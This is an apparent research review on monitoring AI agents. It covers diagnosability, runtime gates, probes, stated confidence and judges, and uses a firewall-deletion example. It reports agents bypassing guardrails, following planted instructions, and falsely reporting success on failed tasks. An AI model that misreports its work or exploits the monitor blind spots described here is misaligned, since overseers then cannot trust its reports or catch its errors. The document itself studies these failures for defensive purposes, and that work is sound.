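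*Safe diagnosability for fault-tolerant supervision of discrete-event systems* (Paoli and Lafortune, 2005) adds a deadline to diagnosability. A fault is safely diagnosable if it is diagnosable and the monitor can always detect it with certainty before the system carries out a forbidden sequence of events. This deadline depends only on the order of events, whereas the fault tolerant time interval in ISO 26262 is a length of time.

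The third version meets the requirement because the cleanup task checks the backup site for a readable copy before each deletion. On 10 May the task reports "copy missing" while the 1 April snapshot still exists.

| What the monitor receives | Normal run | Faulty run | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firewall responses and health checks | "Apply succeeded", then "service healthy" every day | The same | Not diagnosable |
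| The same, plus a quarterly audit | "All copies present" on 30 June | "Copy missing" on 30 June, after two deletions | Diagnosable, but too late |
| The same as the first row, plus a check before each deletion | "Copy found" on 10 May, before the deletion | "Copy missing" on 10 May, before the deletion | Safely diagnosable |

Detecting a fault in time helps only if something can still be done about it. *A fault tolerant architecture for supervisory control of discrete event systems* (Paoli, Sartini and Lafortune, 2008) therefore defines a further property, safe controllability. After the monitor detects the fault, the controller must still be able to prevent an event before the forbidden sequence begins. If the cleanup task reported "copy missing" and then deleted the snapshot anyway, the fault would be safely diagnosable, but the company would still lose its data. The task has to wait for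 the answer and stop if the copy is missing.

In *Decentralized Diagnosis of Event-Driven Systems for Safely Reacting to Failures*, Qiu and Kumar (2005) determine whether faults can be detected in time by checking whether any faulty run still looks like a normal one when it is one event away from becoming unsafe. In their example, an event *a* happens once in a normal run and twice after a fault. The monitor detects the fault in time if the run is still safe after the second *a*. If the second *a* is itself unsafe, the monitor has observed only one *a* before the run becomes unsafe, so it cannot distinguish the faulty run from a normal one in time.

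A company can also delay the last safe moment. If the cleanup task kept snapshots for 100 days instead of 30, the quarterly audit would always come before the deletion, and the second version would become safely diagnosable without any new sensor.

"Copy missing" could also have another cause, such as a full disk at the backup site. The monitor could then establish that the backup had failed, but not that the agent had deleted the wrong rule. That information is enough to protect the snapshot but not to repair the firewall.

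None of these checks would have prevented the first mistake. To stop the agent from deleting the transfer rule, a gate has to recognise the fault before it happens. The matching property in control theory is prognosability. *Active prognosis and diagnosis of modular discrete-event systems* (2025) gives a version that requires a monitor to predict every fault a set number of steps ahead, and notes that every prognosable fault is also diagnosable, meaning that a monitor can identify it afterwards. Some diagnosable faults cannot be predicted. With a check before each deletion, for example, the broken path is diagnosable, but no one can predict it if the records about the transfer rule look just like those of a dead rule.

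### Using the theory without a complete model

A proof of diagnosability covers only the runs in the model. Lafortune and colleagues recall that building suitable models took significant effort even for a heating system with a controller, valve, pump, boiler, fan and coil. Nobody has a model of every way an agent could damage a company's network, so nobody can prove that a monitor would detect all of them.

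Proving that a monitor has a blind spot is much easier, because it requires only one pair of runs, one safe and one failing, that look the same to the monitor. To construct such a pair by hand, an engineer can start from an irreversible action and ask which observation would differ beforehand if something were wrong. If none would, the company needs a new observation or a way to postpone the action.

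Some experimental results fit this account. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) describes a benchmark that injects faults into running agent applications, for example in their tool calls, guardrails and messages between agents. Language models then try to diagnose each fault from the recorded events. Some faults, such as a guardrail that the agent bypassed, show up only in comparison with a normal run. Even the strongest model tested almost never diagnosed these faults from a single recording, but adding a normal run helped with some kinds of fault. This improvement shows that missing information was part of the problem, though the low scores don't prove that the single recordings contained no clue, since a better model might have found one.

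### Which rules can a gate enforce?

No gate can enforce every rule, even if it observes every action. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider considered monitors that watch a program's steps and stop it when the next step would break a rule, and proved that they can enforce only safety properties. A safety property here is a rule that something bad never happens, where each violation occurs at a definite step and no later step can undo it. "Send no messages after reading a file" is a safety property, and a monitor can enforce it by remembering whether the program has read a file.

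A rule that something good must eventually happen is not a safety property. Schneider gives the example of a customer who has paid for a service. A monitor can stop the seller from doing anything except providing the service, but it cannot guarantee the service, because the seller may do nothing and it never becomes too late to provide it.

A deadline would create such a step, but the monitor still couldn't enforce the rule. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) distinguishes actions that a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe, such as the tick of a clock. A monitor can enforce "no login for three time units after a failure" because it can block logins. But it can't enforce "deliver within three time units of every request", because if the delivery hasn't happened by the deadline, the monitor would have to stop time to prevent a violation.

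Unlike Schneider's monitors, a gate on an AI agent can block one call and let the agent continue. In *What Can Be Enforced?*, Ray (2026) works out what such a gate can enforce when the calls are irreversible. The gate must stop every violation and never block or change an action in a run that complies with the rule. Ray proves that a gate can do both only for safety properties, and only if it can recognise each violation from the actions so far and the facts available to it. The proof assumes that those facts are correct.

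Under the rule "every deletion is eventually followed by a tested restore", the gate has to allow any deletion the agent proposes, because a tested restore may follow and the run would then comply. If the restore never comes, the agent has broken the rule and the gate cannot bring the data back. Ray's example is a rule that a confirmation must follow every payment. A monitor could enforce that rule if it could hold each payment until the confirmation arrived, but a gate that must decide immediately cannot.

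The rule "no deletion before a tested restore" protects the same data, and a gate can enforce it. The gate marks each snapshot that passes a restore test and blocks the deletion of any unmarked snapshot. This works because the decision depends only on events that happened before the agent proposed the deletion.

Ray assumes that the gate has correct facts. But if the restore test reads the local snapshot instead of the one at the backup site, the gate will enforce the rule as written and the company will still lose its data. "Delete only firewall rules that nothing needs" has a similar weakness, because no program can look up whether something will need a rule next month.

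A set of rules can also fail silently by never blocking anything. Ray shows that no program can check for this in general if the rules use two counters that can go both up and down. A program can do this for a simpler class of rules, including spending caps for each recipient and bans on sending messages after the user withdraws permission.

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, rates runtime monitoring as the best available combination of practicality and demonstrated safety gains, but finds that the methods it reviews guarantee safety only for the next step or a few steps ahead. The rule about tested restores works even across the eight weeks between the two deletions in the firewall example, because the gate only has to keep the marks and doesn't have to predict anything.

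### The trade-off between misses and false blocks

Many rules require the gate to make a judgement, such as whether a firewall rule is still in use. Ray uses Neyman and Pearson's 1933 theorem to show how good that judgement can be when the available evidence is fixed.

Suppose a gate reviews proposed deletions of firewall rules, and each proposal comes with one of three patterns of evidence. The percentages here are invented. A pattern's likelihood ratio is the share of harmful deletions that show it divided by the share of harmless deletions that show it.

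| Evidence about the rule | Share of harmful deletions | Share of harmless deletions | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent traffic | 50% | 5% | 10 |
| No recent traffic, but a description that names a live service | 30% | 15% | 2 |
| No recent traffic and no description | 20% | 80% | 0.25 |

The best gate first blocks the kinds of deletion with the highest ratio of harmful to harmless cases. If it blocks only deletions of rules with recent traffic, it misses 50% of the harmful deletions and blocks 5% of the harmless ones. If it also blocks deletions of rules whose description names a live service, it misses 20% of the harmful deletions and blocks 20% of the harmless ones.

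To miss only 5%, the monitor must also block three-quarters of the deletions in the last row. It has no evidence that distinguishes these deletions from one another, so it has to choose which to block at random, and its false blocks rise to 80%.

According to the theorem, no other rule based on the same evidence can have a lower rate of false blocks at the same miss rate, even if it uses a larger model or a vote among ten models. Combining models can still help when each one uses the evidence imperfectly. In a small check by Ray, the average of three judges had an AUROC of 0.839, compared with 0.814 for the best of the three, although Ray did not test whether the difference could be due to chance. Beating the theorem's limit requires new evidence, such as a year of traffic records that would separate the harmful deletions in the last row from the harmless ones.

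Another of Ray's experiments shows how much one extra fact, the source of an instruction, can matter. It uses 123 tool calls from AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that face hostile instructions. Each call appears twice with identical wording, once prompted by an instruction from the user and once by an instruction in a tool's output, where instructions carry no authority.

To tell an unauthorised call from an authorised one, a judge must receive the source of the instruction and be able to use that evidence. A judge that receives only the call cannot do better than chance. When judges also received the source, a model with 7 billion parameters gave the unauthorised version the higher score in 116 of the 123 pairs. A model with 3 billion parameters did so in 15 pairs and tied the other 108, and one with half a billion tied all 123.

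### A test of 23 judges

In a broader test, Ray had 23 judges, mostly general language models, score 132 items from AgentDojo. The items were 97 ordinary user tasks, counted as compliant, and 35 goals an attacker might plant, counted as violations. The judges' AUROC ranged from 0.660 to 0.858, and larger models did not consistently do better.

Ray then turned each judge into a gate by setting a threshold from the scores of known violations. The method keeps the expected miss rate below a chosen target if future violations resemble the known ones. At a 5% target, all 23 gates blocked everything. At a 10% target, the gate built on Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, blocked 78% of the compliant items and missed about 1% of the violations.

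These results make the judges look worse than they are, because each threshold came from only 17 or 18 of the 35 violations. The method needs at least 19 examples to support a 5% target without blocking everything. It can support a 10% target with 17 or 18, but only if the threshold is as low as the lowest score among them. That is why the gate missed far fewer violations than its target allowed and blocked so many harmless items. A company calibrating a gate against silent failures could easily have the same problem, because it would know of few examples.

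The items were also short instruction strings rather than infrastructure changes. The judges received no tool output and no history of the agent's actions. Whether an item counted as a violation depended on its source, and Ray notes that the text of several violations did not indicate the source.

On a separate set of 60 labelled tool calls, a judge built on Qwen2.5-7B reached an AUROC of 0.98. At the same 10% target, its gate blocked only 3% of the compliant calls. The results on the two sets differ so much that neither is a good guide to how a gate would perform on firewall changes.

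### How misses add up

A miss rate that seems acceptable for one change can be unacceptable over a year of changes. Let q be the share of proposed changes that are violations, β the gate's miss rate and H the number of changes. If the changes are independent of one another, the probability that at least one violation gets through is:

1 − (1 − qβ)^H

Suppose each of 500 changes has a 1% chance of being a violation, and the gate misses 20% of violations. Each change then has a 0.2% chance of being a missed violation, and the chance of at least one miss is 1 − 0.998^500, or about 63%. Lowering that chance to 5% would require cutting the miss rate from 20% to about 1%. With the invented evidence in the earlier table, a gate with a 1% miss rate would block 96% of the harmless deletions.

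The 63% figure assumes independence, which may not hold for language models because they can repeat a mistake on similar inputs. In the extreme case, the 500 changes include exactly five violations, all of the same kind, and the gate misses either all of them or none. The chance of at least one miss is then only 20%, but a miss lets all five violations through. The average number of misses is still one.

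Ray also gives a guarantee that does not require changes to be independent. It divides the total risk the company will accept by the number of changes, so a 5% risk over 500 changes allows a miss rate of only 0.01%. Calibrating a gate to that rate without blocking everything would take about 10,000 known violations. Ray shows that calibrating on whole sequences of changes avoids this division, but the company would then need past sequences that resemble future ones, with every violation in them labelled.

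### Blocking changes what the agent does next

All these calculations assume that the gate's decisions don't affect later proposals. In practice, an agent that cannot delete a firewall rule may stop and ask the user, or try to disable the rule or replace the whole rule set.

Ray uses two imaginary systems to show why this matters. In both, the judge gives the same scores, and the agent behaves identically as long as the gate blocks nothing. After a block, the first system's agent stops safely, while the second's may propose a new violation. The second system therefore needs more intervention to stay safe. No amount of data from unblocked runs could reveal this difference, so a company has to test an agent with the gate switched on.

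Ray did this with 389 AgentDojo tasks, each containing a planted instruction that the agent should have ignored. The agent ran every task with and without a gate. With a gate that blocked few calls, the agent avoided 29 violations that it committed without the gate, but it committed 22 new ones. With a much stricter gate, it avoided 34 and committed five new ones.

Some of these differences are probably due to chance, because the same tasks produced 45 violations in one ungated run and 38 in another. The 22 new violations are therefore weak evidence about how often blocking causes harm, but they show that a gate's benefit can be much smaller than the number of violations it prevents.

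A gate can block fewer harmless proposals if it takes into account what it has already blocked. Ray calculates the difference for a simple model in which the agent gets one more attempt after a block. The judge's score for the second proposal is always the same, but the proposal is a violation 60% of the time if the first one looked suspicious and 2% of the time if it didn't. If the allowed risk of a violation getting through is 5%, a gate with one fixed threshold blocks an average of 1.14 harmless proposals per task, while a gate that takes the first proposal into account blocks 0.55.

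## Does a language model give any warning before it commits to an error?

A gate that already makes the best use of its evidence can improve only by getting more, and the model that wrote the call may be a source. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token it computes long lists of numbers called activations. If these numbers differ when the model is about to make a mistake, a gate could use them to block the call before the harness runs it. Other possible signals are the model's stated confidence, disagreement among its answers to the same question, and its written reasoning.

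### Silent commitment failure

Ruddell (2026) argues in *Silent Commitment Failure in Instruction-Tuned Language Models* that some models give no usable warning. He defines a silent commitment failure as one in which a model settles on a wrong answer and produces it without any signal that would let a monitor or a person intervene first. Commitment is the point at which the direction of the answer becomes fixed. The warning margin, which is the number of tokens between the first reliable signal and commitment, is zero in these failures.

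Ruddell also measures whether an intervention, such as a reminder to check for contradictions, can redirect the model before it finishes. Together, the two measurements define four regimes. Each regime describes a model on one kind of task, so the same model can be in different regimes for different tasks.

| Regime | Warning before commitment | Correction works | Ruddell's advice |
|---|---|---|---|
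| Governable | Yes | Yes | Detect and correct errors automatically |
| Monitor Only | Yes | No | Block the action or have a person approve it |
| Steer Blind | No | Yes | Verify consequential actions outside the model |
| Ungovernable | No | No | Use another model or an external verifier, or don't deploy the agent autonomously |

Three of the six models tested for a warning signal could follow the test format. Of these, Microsoft's Phi-3-mini gave a warning before committing to an error, while Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct did not.

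In the main test, the model is told to take 8, double it, subtract 4, and multiply by the number of steps taken so far. The expected answer is 12 × 3 = 36. A second version of the prompt also defines reading the problem as a step and then leads the model to 12 × 4 = 48, which Ruddell counts as wrong.

Trajectory tension is a quantity derived from a model's activations while it answers. For Phi-3-mini it was 1,582 with the ordinary prompt and 2,806 with the added definition. The spike began at token 37 and the model committed to the answer 48 at token 94, which leaves a margin of 57 tokens, or one to two seconds on a consumer graphics card. Mistral-7B-Instruct also answered 48, but it committed at token 10 and its tension stayed flat at 739.

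These results come from greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable next token. With random sampling, the warning became much less reliable. In 50 runs on the same question, Phi-3-mini showed a spike in only 17. It locked into an answer in 48 runs, 31 of them with no spike beforehand.

Both Phi-3-mini and Mistral-7B-Instruct responded to corrections. Ruddell therefore classes Phi-3-mini as Governable under greedy decoding and Mistral-7B-Instruct as Steer Blind. He did not finish the correction tests for Llama, and he placed no model in the other two regimes.

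He also argues that pretraining determines whether a model produces the signal, so a company cannot add it later by fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples). His evidence is a second arithmetic test, in which the prompt tells the model to work out 2 + 3 × 6 in the wrong order and answer 30. The misleading prompt raised a related measure of the activations 68-fold in Phi-3-mini but only 1.3-fold in the base version of Mistral-7B. In two fine-tuned versions of Mistral-7B, the measure barely changed.

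### Problems with the experiment

In both tests, the "wrong" answer follows from the prompt. If reading the problem counts as a step, four steps have happened before the multiplication, and 48 is correct. A model that answers 48 with no sign of conflict may have accepted that definition of a step. The firewall agent's mistake is different because nobody told it that ten days without traffic proves a rule is unused.

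A better test would use errors that models make unprompted. Ruddell reports some of these. When told that John is taller than Mary and Mary is taller than John, Phi-3-mini, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and a Google model all answered that John was taller. But he gives only the models' answers to such questions and doesn't report whether the tension rose.

The measurement is also hard to check. Ruddell offers the formula for trajectory tension on request but has not published it. His detection threshold is four times the baseline, yet the two published figures for Phi-3-mini differ by a factor of less than two. Readers cannot reconcile these numbers without the formula. He gives no false-alarm rate and leaves a full comparison of thresholds to later work.

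Ruddell compares an instruction-tuned Phi-3-mini with a base Mistral model and fine-tunes only Mistral, which further weakens the fine-tuning claim. One round of fine-tuning cut Mistral's measurements from over 100 to about 2 with both prompts. The ratio between the two prompts' measurements stayed close to one, even though the activations had clearly changed a great deal. A ratio from one arithmetic problem is weak evidence that pretraining fixes the signal permanently.

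Ruddell acknowledges several limits. The sample is too small to show how common the problem is, and no model he tested has more than 7 billion parameters. Phi-3-mini and Mistral differ in training data and supervision as well as architecture, so he cannot say which difference produces the signal. For the 50-run comparison, he used the base version of Mistral instead of the instruction-tuned version that he classes as silent. He also discloses that he founded SnailSafe.ai, which sells governance assessments based on this method. This commercial interest makes independent replication more important, but replication is harder because the formula is unpublished.

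The drop to 17 spikes in 50 runs is more informative than the difference between models, because it comes from one model on one question. It suggests that a company would have to test any such warning with the sampling settings it uses in production.

### Distance from successful runs

In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) looked for failure signals in agents that use tools. Their collection of runs, SILENT-Bench, builds on τ-bench, a test in which an agent serves simulated airline and retail customers. A run succeeds if the database ends in the correct state, whatever the agent tells the customer. In the main set, an agent built on Llama-3.1-8B succeeded in 64 of 660 runs.

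Their detector learns what successful runs look like and measures how far a new run departs from them. Just before each action, it records the model's activations as a list h of d numbers (4,096 for this model). From successful runs alone it calculates the mean μ and standard deviation σ of each number. The score of step t is:

z_t = ‖(h_t − μ) / σ‖ / √d

A step's score is the root mean square of its numbers' distances from their means, measured in standard deviations. If a step had only two numbers, 3 and 1 standard deviations from their means, its score would be √((9 + 1) / 2), or about 2.2. A run's score is its highest step score.

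The method needs no examples of failure, which is useful when a company knows of few silent failures. It does need a reference set of verified successful runs, and a new set for each different agent or kind of task.

The activation score had an AUROC of 0.787, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.708 to 0.857. Some of this came from run length, since transcript length alone reached an AUROC of 0.640. After a statistical correction for length, the activation score's AUROC fell to 0.679.

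Many of the failures included a tool error, which an ordinary log would record. On a partly different set of runs with no tool errors (73 failures and 62 successes), the AUROC was 0.624, with an interval from 0.523 to 0.720. This result is the most relevant to the deleted firewall rule and is only modestly better than chance.

Even so, most failures in SILENT-Bench are unlike the firewall example, in which the agent does harm by completing its task. Naagarajan and Streif replayed each failed run and checked, after every step, whether the correct actions could still bring the database to the right state. Only 66 of the 596 failures (11%) had a step after which they no longer could. In the other 530, the agent stopped or handed the customer to a person while success was still possible.

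A smaller set of runs included 82 failures in which the agent called a tool that changes data and got the call wrong, and 62 in which it gave up. The detector's AUROC was 0.902 on the wrong calls and 0.763 on the runs where the agent gave up. These figures are optimistic because the same 21 successful runs served as both the reference and the comparison. Some of the wrong calls changed no data because they contained invented order numbers, which the database rejected with an error.

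Scoring a finished run is easier than warning before an action. The detector takes the highest score from the whole run, but a gate must allow or block each call before the later steps exist. The activations are available in time, so a live version is possible, but it is less clear whether the score rises at the right moment. Naagarajan and Streif used the highest-scoring step to guess where a run had gone wrong, and were right in 53% of failed airline runs and 12% of failed retail runs. Always picking the last step would have been right in 88% of the airline runs and 96% of the retail runs.

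That comparison puts the detector at a disadvantage, because the labels place most unfinished tasks at or near the end by convention. But it gives no reason to think the score would have stopped a harmful call in time.

False alarms are also a problem. A version that also used tool errors and the text of the run caught 63% of failures at a false-alarm rate of 10%. At those rates, about one alarm in four is real if 5% of runs fail, and about one in sixteen if 1% fail. Naagarajan and Streif recommend using the scores to decide which runs people should review first.

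### Probes trained to recognise errors

Researchers can use labelled mistakes to train a probe, a small classifier that predicts from a model's activations whether its output is wrong. Ghasemabadi and Niu (2025), in *Can LLMs Predict Their Own Failures?*, built one called Gnosis. It uses both activations from the whole answer and attention maps, which record how strongly the model connects each token with earlier ones.

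Across four models with 1.7 to 20 billion parameters, Gnosis had an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.96 on competition mathematics, 0.83 to 0.89 on trivia and 0.74 to 0.82 on academic questions. The average probability that the models gave their own tokens had an AUROC of only 0.63 to 0.79 on trivia. On mathematics and trivia, Gnosis was almost as accurate after 40% of an answer as at the end, so it can give a warning while the model is still writing. But these were questions with known answers, and the models took no actions.

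Ruddell cites Ghasemabadi and Niu's Gnosis to support his theory, and suggests that silent models have weak internal signals of correctness. But Ghasemabadi and Niu tested none of his models, and they found a usable signal in every model they did test.

Yeats, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model*, applied simpler probes to tool calls. They gave 750 requests to each of 18 open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, and labelled every response as correct or incorrect. The probes read the activations at the last token of the finished call. The harness has not yet run the call at that point, so a gate could use the result.

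The probes' AUROC was above 0.80 for most of the models tested, and about 0.06 higher for models with 70 billion parameters than for those with about 8 billion. The errors included calls that looked valid but contained a wrong value, which standard logging might not record. Probes trained on some kinds of error could also detect others, often with an AUROC above 0.75. This is useful because a company cannot collect examples of every mistake in advance.

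The false-alarm rates were high. To catch 90% of wrong calls, the probes flagged about 34% of correct calls from the largest models and 50% to 60% from the smaller ones. If 10 calls in 1,000 are wrong, a probe on a large model would catch nine of them and also flag about 337 correct ones. A gate that interrupted the agent at every flag would be impractical for routine work, but the score could help decide which calls get a slower check. The requests were short and clear, so the results may not carry over to long tasks with vague instructions.

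In *Doomed from the Start*, Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026) used probes to predict early in a run whether the agent would fail. They tested three models with up to 7 billion parameters in a crafting game and a simulated online shop. With Qwen-2.5-7B in the game, the probes had an AUROC of 0.86 after the first round, while predictions from the agent's behaviour were barely better than chance. With Qwen3-1.7B in the shop, their AUROC rose from 0.59 in the first round to 0.90 in the third.

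One of the models was Llama-3.2-3B, whose instruction-tuned version showed no spike in Ruddell's test. In the shop, its activations provided little information about failure in the first two rounds but became informative later. The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, but the results suggest that a model's activations can contain information about failure even when Ruddell's measure shows no spike.

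Ruan and colleagues wanted to save computing power by stopping runs that were likely to fail. In the best case, they cut the number of generated tokens by 60% while aiming to keep 90% of the runs that would have succeeded. Proving that a monitor meets a stricter target takes more data. To show with 95% confidence that it keeps at least 99% of successful runs, a tester needs 299 such runs, and the monitor must not stop any of them.

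Probes can work even before the model writes anything. The 2026 study *LLMs Encode Their Failures* trains them on activations at the end of the prompt. A warning at that point can reflect only how likely the model is to fail at the task, because there is no answer or tool call to judge yet.

### Stated confidence

The simplest way to get a warning is to ask the model how likely it is to succeed. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) did this with three of the strongest models available at the start of 2026. Each model attempted 100 difficult programming tasks. A second agent built on the same model estimated the chance of success from the information available before, during or after the work.

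| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average estimate after the work | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| AUROC before the work | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC halfway through | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| AUROC after the work | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC after a search for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

All three models greatly overestimated their success. The estimates were also poor at separating successes from failures. With only 100 tasks, the differences between the AUROC values could be due to chance.

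Overconfidence alone would be easy to fix. For GPT-5.2-Codex, rescaling the estimates reduced the average gap between stated confidence and actual success from 0.42 to 0.01. But rescaling keeps the tasks in the same order of confidence, so it doesn't help a gate identify which ones will fail.

A fall in confidence during a run was not a useful warning either. Claude's average estimate of the chance of success fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% three-quarters of the way through, but it fell by a similar amount whether the run succeeded or failed. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) also found that Claude models became worse at predicting success as they worked, although in that study they grew more overconfident. Most of the OpenAI models it tested improved modestly.

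In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) tested four models on runs of up to 50 steps and found that the agents' stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the current step number. The paper also shows that accurate confidence at each step doesn't give accurate confidence in the whole run. For example, if two steps each have a 90% chance of being correct, the chance that both are correct is 81% when errors are independent, but 90% when they always occur together.

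Training can make an agent's stated confidence more accurate. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) describes a 7-billion-parameter agent that was rewarded when its confidence matched the outcome. It became better at identifying which tasks it would fail, without solving fewer of them. In the main test, though, it did not become better at telling which of several attempts at the same task would fail. A gate needs this second ability, because if it relied only on how often firewall cleanups go wrong, it would treat every deletion as risky, including the harmless ones.

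### Disagreement and written reasoning

Another approach is to give the model the same request several times and treat disagreement among the answers as a sign of uncertainty. This needs no access to activations, but the computation required grows with the number of samples. It also fails when the model makes the same mistake every time. If, in every run, the firewall agent takes ten days without traffic as proof that the rule is no longer needed, the samples will agree on deleting it.

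Agreement between different models can also be misleading. Kaddour and colleagues had three models predict whether a programming task would succeed before work on it began. The models agreed in 87% of cases, but only 13% of those shared predictions were correct. When the reviewing agents looked for bugs in finished work, they agreed in 44% of cases and were right in 38% of those. These figures concern predictions of success, so they are only indirect evidence about whether sampling a tool call repeatedly would expose an error.

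The probabilities that a model assigns to text can also fail to reveal a problem that affects its next action. *Robustness Analysis of Agentic AI to Inconsistent and Incomplete Tool Responses* (2026) describes inserting faulty tool responses into an agent's work. One kind of inconsistent response did not clearly show up in these probabilities but could change the agent's most likely next action. In eight of nine such changes, the new action was a call to the same data-modifying tool. More obvious faults usually made the agent read the data again.

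An agent's written reasoning might reveal a bad assumption before it acts. The halfway estimates in the programming study partly test this, because the second agent could read the first agent's work so far, including its reasoning. The AUROC ranged from 0.49 to 0.64 across the three models and three points in the work, so failures were not easy to predict even with the reasoning available.

Explanations were sometimes more useful than the probability estimates that came with them. In one task, an ordinary review gave a patch an 85% chance of being correct. A reviewer told to look for bugs noticed that a later function would leave the new field out of the output and gave the patch 25%, and it failed. In another task, the estimate before the agent started work was 45%, and the explanation named a setting that the agent might not know. After seeing a plausible patch, a reviewer raised the estimate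 to 82%, but that patch also failed.

These two examples show that written reasoning can give a person something specific to check. If the firewall agent wrote that a rule was unused because its counter had been at zero for ten days, a colleague who knew about the monthly transfer would see the mistake. Because the examples were selected, we can't tell from them how often written reasoning exposes an error.

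### Which signals could a company use?

Most of the stronger results require access to a model's activations. A company that runs an open model on its own computers can collect them, and Ruan and colleagues note that vLLM, a widely used program for running such models, now supports this. Customers of a closed model generally receive only its output, so the provider would have to run the probe and share its score.

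| Signal | Tested on agents' actions? | Models tested | Needs activations? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory tension (Ruddell) | No, arithmetic questions | 3 to 7 billion parameters | Yes |
| Distance from successful runs (Naagarajan and Streif) | Yes, after the run | Mostly 8 billion, some up to 70 billion | Yes |
| Gnosis (Ghasemabadi and Niu) | No, questions with known answers | 1.7 to 20 billion | Yes |
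| Tool-call probes (Yeats and colleagues) | Yes, single calls | 1 to 70 billion | Yes |
| Early-failure probes (Ruan and colleagues) | Yes, a game and a simulated shop | 1.7 to 7 billion | Yes |
| Stated confidence (Kaddour and colleagues) | Yes, programming | Leading closed models of early 2026 | No |

Stated confidence was the only signal tested on leading closed models, and it worked poorly. The tool-call probes improved with model size, which is some reason to expect useful signals in larger models. However, the largest model in that study had 70 billion parameters. None of these experiments involved changes to firewalls or cloud settings.

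Even a perfect probe might not have prevented the deletion of the firewall rule. A model computes its activations from the text it has received, so if the records for this transfer rule look identical to those for an unused rule, the activations will be identical. A probe might detect uncertainty in both cases, and a gate could then refer either deletion to an engineer. But if the model treats ten days without traffic as proof that a rule is unused, there may be no uncertainty to detect.

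## Can a monitor outside the model tell that an agent has failed?

A company that cannot read a model's activations can still use three sources of evidence. The transcript contains the user's request and the agent's messages. The record of tool calls lists each command and its result. The company can also query the database or firewall directly to check the state of the system.

In the firewall example, the agent reports in its last message that it removed the unused rules. The call record also shows that the hit counter read zero and that the firewall returned a success code. A query to the firewall confirms that the rule is gone. A monitor could detect the harm only by checking the backup site on or after 1 April.

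### False success in customer-service runs

A false success is an agent's report that a task is done when the state of the system shows that it is not. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) looked for false successes in 9,876 runs of τ²-bench by agents from eight model families. τ²-bench is a successor to τ-bench that adds telecom customers to the airline and retail ones. Both benchmarks score a run by the system's final state.

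Of these runs, 1,730 failed. Advani sorted the failures by searching each agent's last message for phrases that claim completion, admit failure or hand the customer to a person. It labelled 616 failures as false successes and 753 as admitted failures, and left 361 unclear. Human reviewers agreed with 91.5% of 200 sampled labels. False successes made up 13% of failures by GPT-5.2 but 79% of failures by Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a model trained to reason at length before it answers.

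Advani then asked five language models to judge whether the agent had completed its task in each of 295 runs. The best combination of judge and prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the agent's last message removed, had an AUROC of 0.640. Three judges also received the task specification, including the expected actions, and the best of them reached 0.632. The judges included GPT-4o and o3-mini, which are well behind current models, so stronger judges may do better. A judge also performed near chance on SILENT-Bench, Naagarajan and Streif's collection of agent runs.

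Much simpler classifiers did better. They count words and word pairs in a run and learn from labelled examples which ones are more common in false successes. On tasks absent from the training data, their AUROC was about 0.83 to 0.85. It fell to 0.70 or less when Advani trained them on airline runs and tested them on retail runs, or the reverse. With 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new domain, the best classifier's AUROC recovered to 0.83.

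Some of this advantage may come from the labels. A failed run counted as a false success only if its last message contained a phrase that claimed completion, but a successful run needed no such phrase. A classifier could gain accuracy by recognising the phrases. When Advani hid the 30 main trigger words, the AUROC barely changed in an easier test where the same tasks could appear in training and testing. A classifier trained without the last messages still reached 0.92, so the phrases cannot explain the whole result.

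Advani also reports that a classifier finds four to eight times as many false successes as the best judge when both flag the same share of runs, but the two were not tested on comparable sets of runs. The published figures imply that about 45% of the judge's test runs were false successes, compared with about 7% of the classifier's. At the 45% rate, a judge that flags 10% of runs can catch at most 22% of the false successes, and this one caught 13%. The judge was still poor, because only 58% of its flags were right, compared with about 45% for random flags.

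### Why confident language misleads judges

"Your refund has been processed" usually follows a real refund, so a judge has some reason to treat it as evidence of success, but an agent can also mistakenly write it when no refund was issued. For three of the judges, Advani compared the average failure scores, from 0 to 1, of failed runs that claimed completion and failed runs that admitted failure. The runs that claimed completion scored 0.27 to 0.36 lower. A judge that had checked the actions would have given both groups high scores.

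Most judges improved little or not at all without the last message, so confident language cannot be the only problem. When Advani removed all the agent's prose and left only the user's requests, the tool calls and their results, the AUROC ranged from 0.48 to 0.61. The judges were also bad at telling from the tool calls whether the task was complete.

A judge can do much better when it has a definite procedure to check. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) built a scripted customer-support agent that always acts correctly, then inserted one mistake per run, such as a refund without an eligibility check. Four of the six kinds of mistake left the reply to the customer unchanged. A 14-billion-parameter judge that received only the request and the reply flagged 34% to 76% of these mistakes, depending on the kind. But it flagged the matching correct runs just as often, so it could not tell faulty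 runs from correct ones.

When the same model then received every step and an instruction to check each one, it flagged all 200 of those mistakes and none of 100 correct runs. But it caught only 18% of the runs in which the agent had added an invented promise to its reply. The successful checks relied on a short written procedure. An instruction to remove unused firewall rules comes with no such procedure, and a judge may accept the ten-day counter as readily as the agent did.

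### A second benchmark with older agents

Advani repeated the study on AppWorld, where agents operate simulated apps for email, payments and shopping. The agents used GPT-4o, GPT-4-Turbo, LLaMA-3 and DeepSeekCoder, all considerably older than the models in the customer-service runs. Each agent writes "success" or "fail" to a database when it finishes, so the labels don't depend on the wording of a message. Of 1,879 failed runs with such an entry, the agent had written "success" in 1,425 (75.8%). Advani excluded two agent designs that always wrote "success" when they finished.

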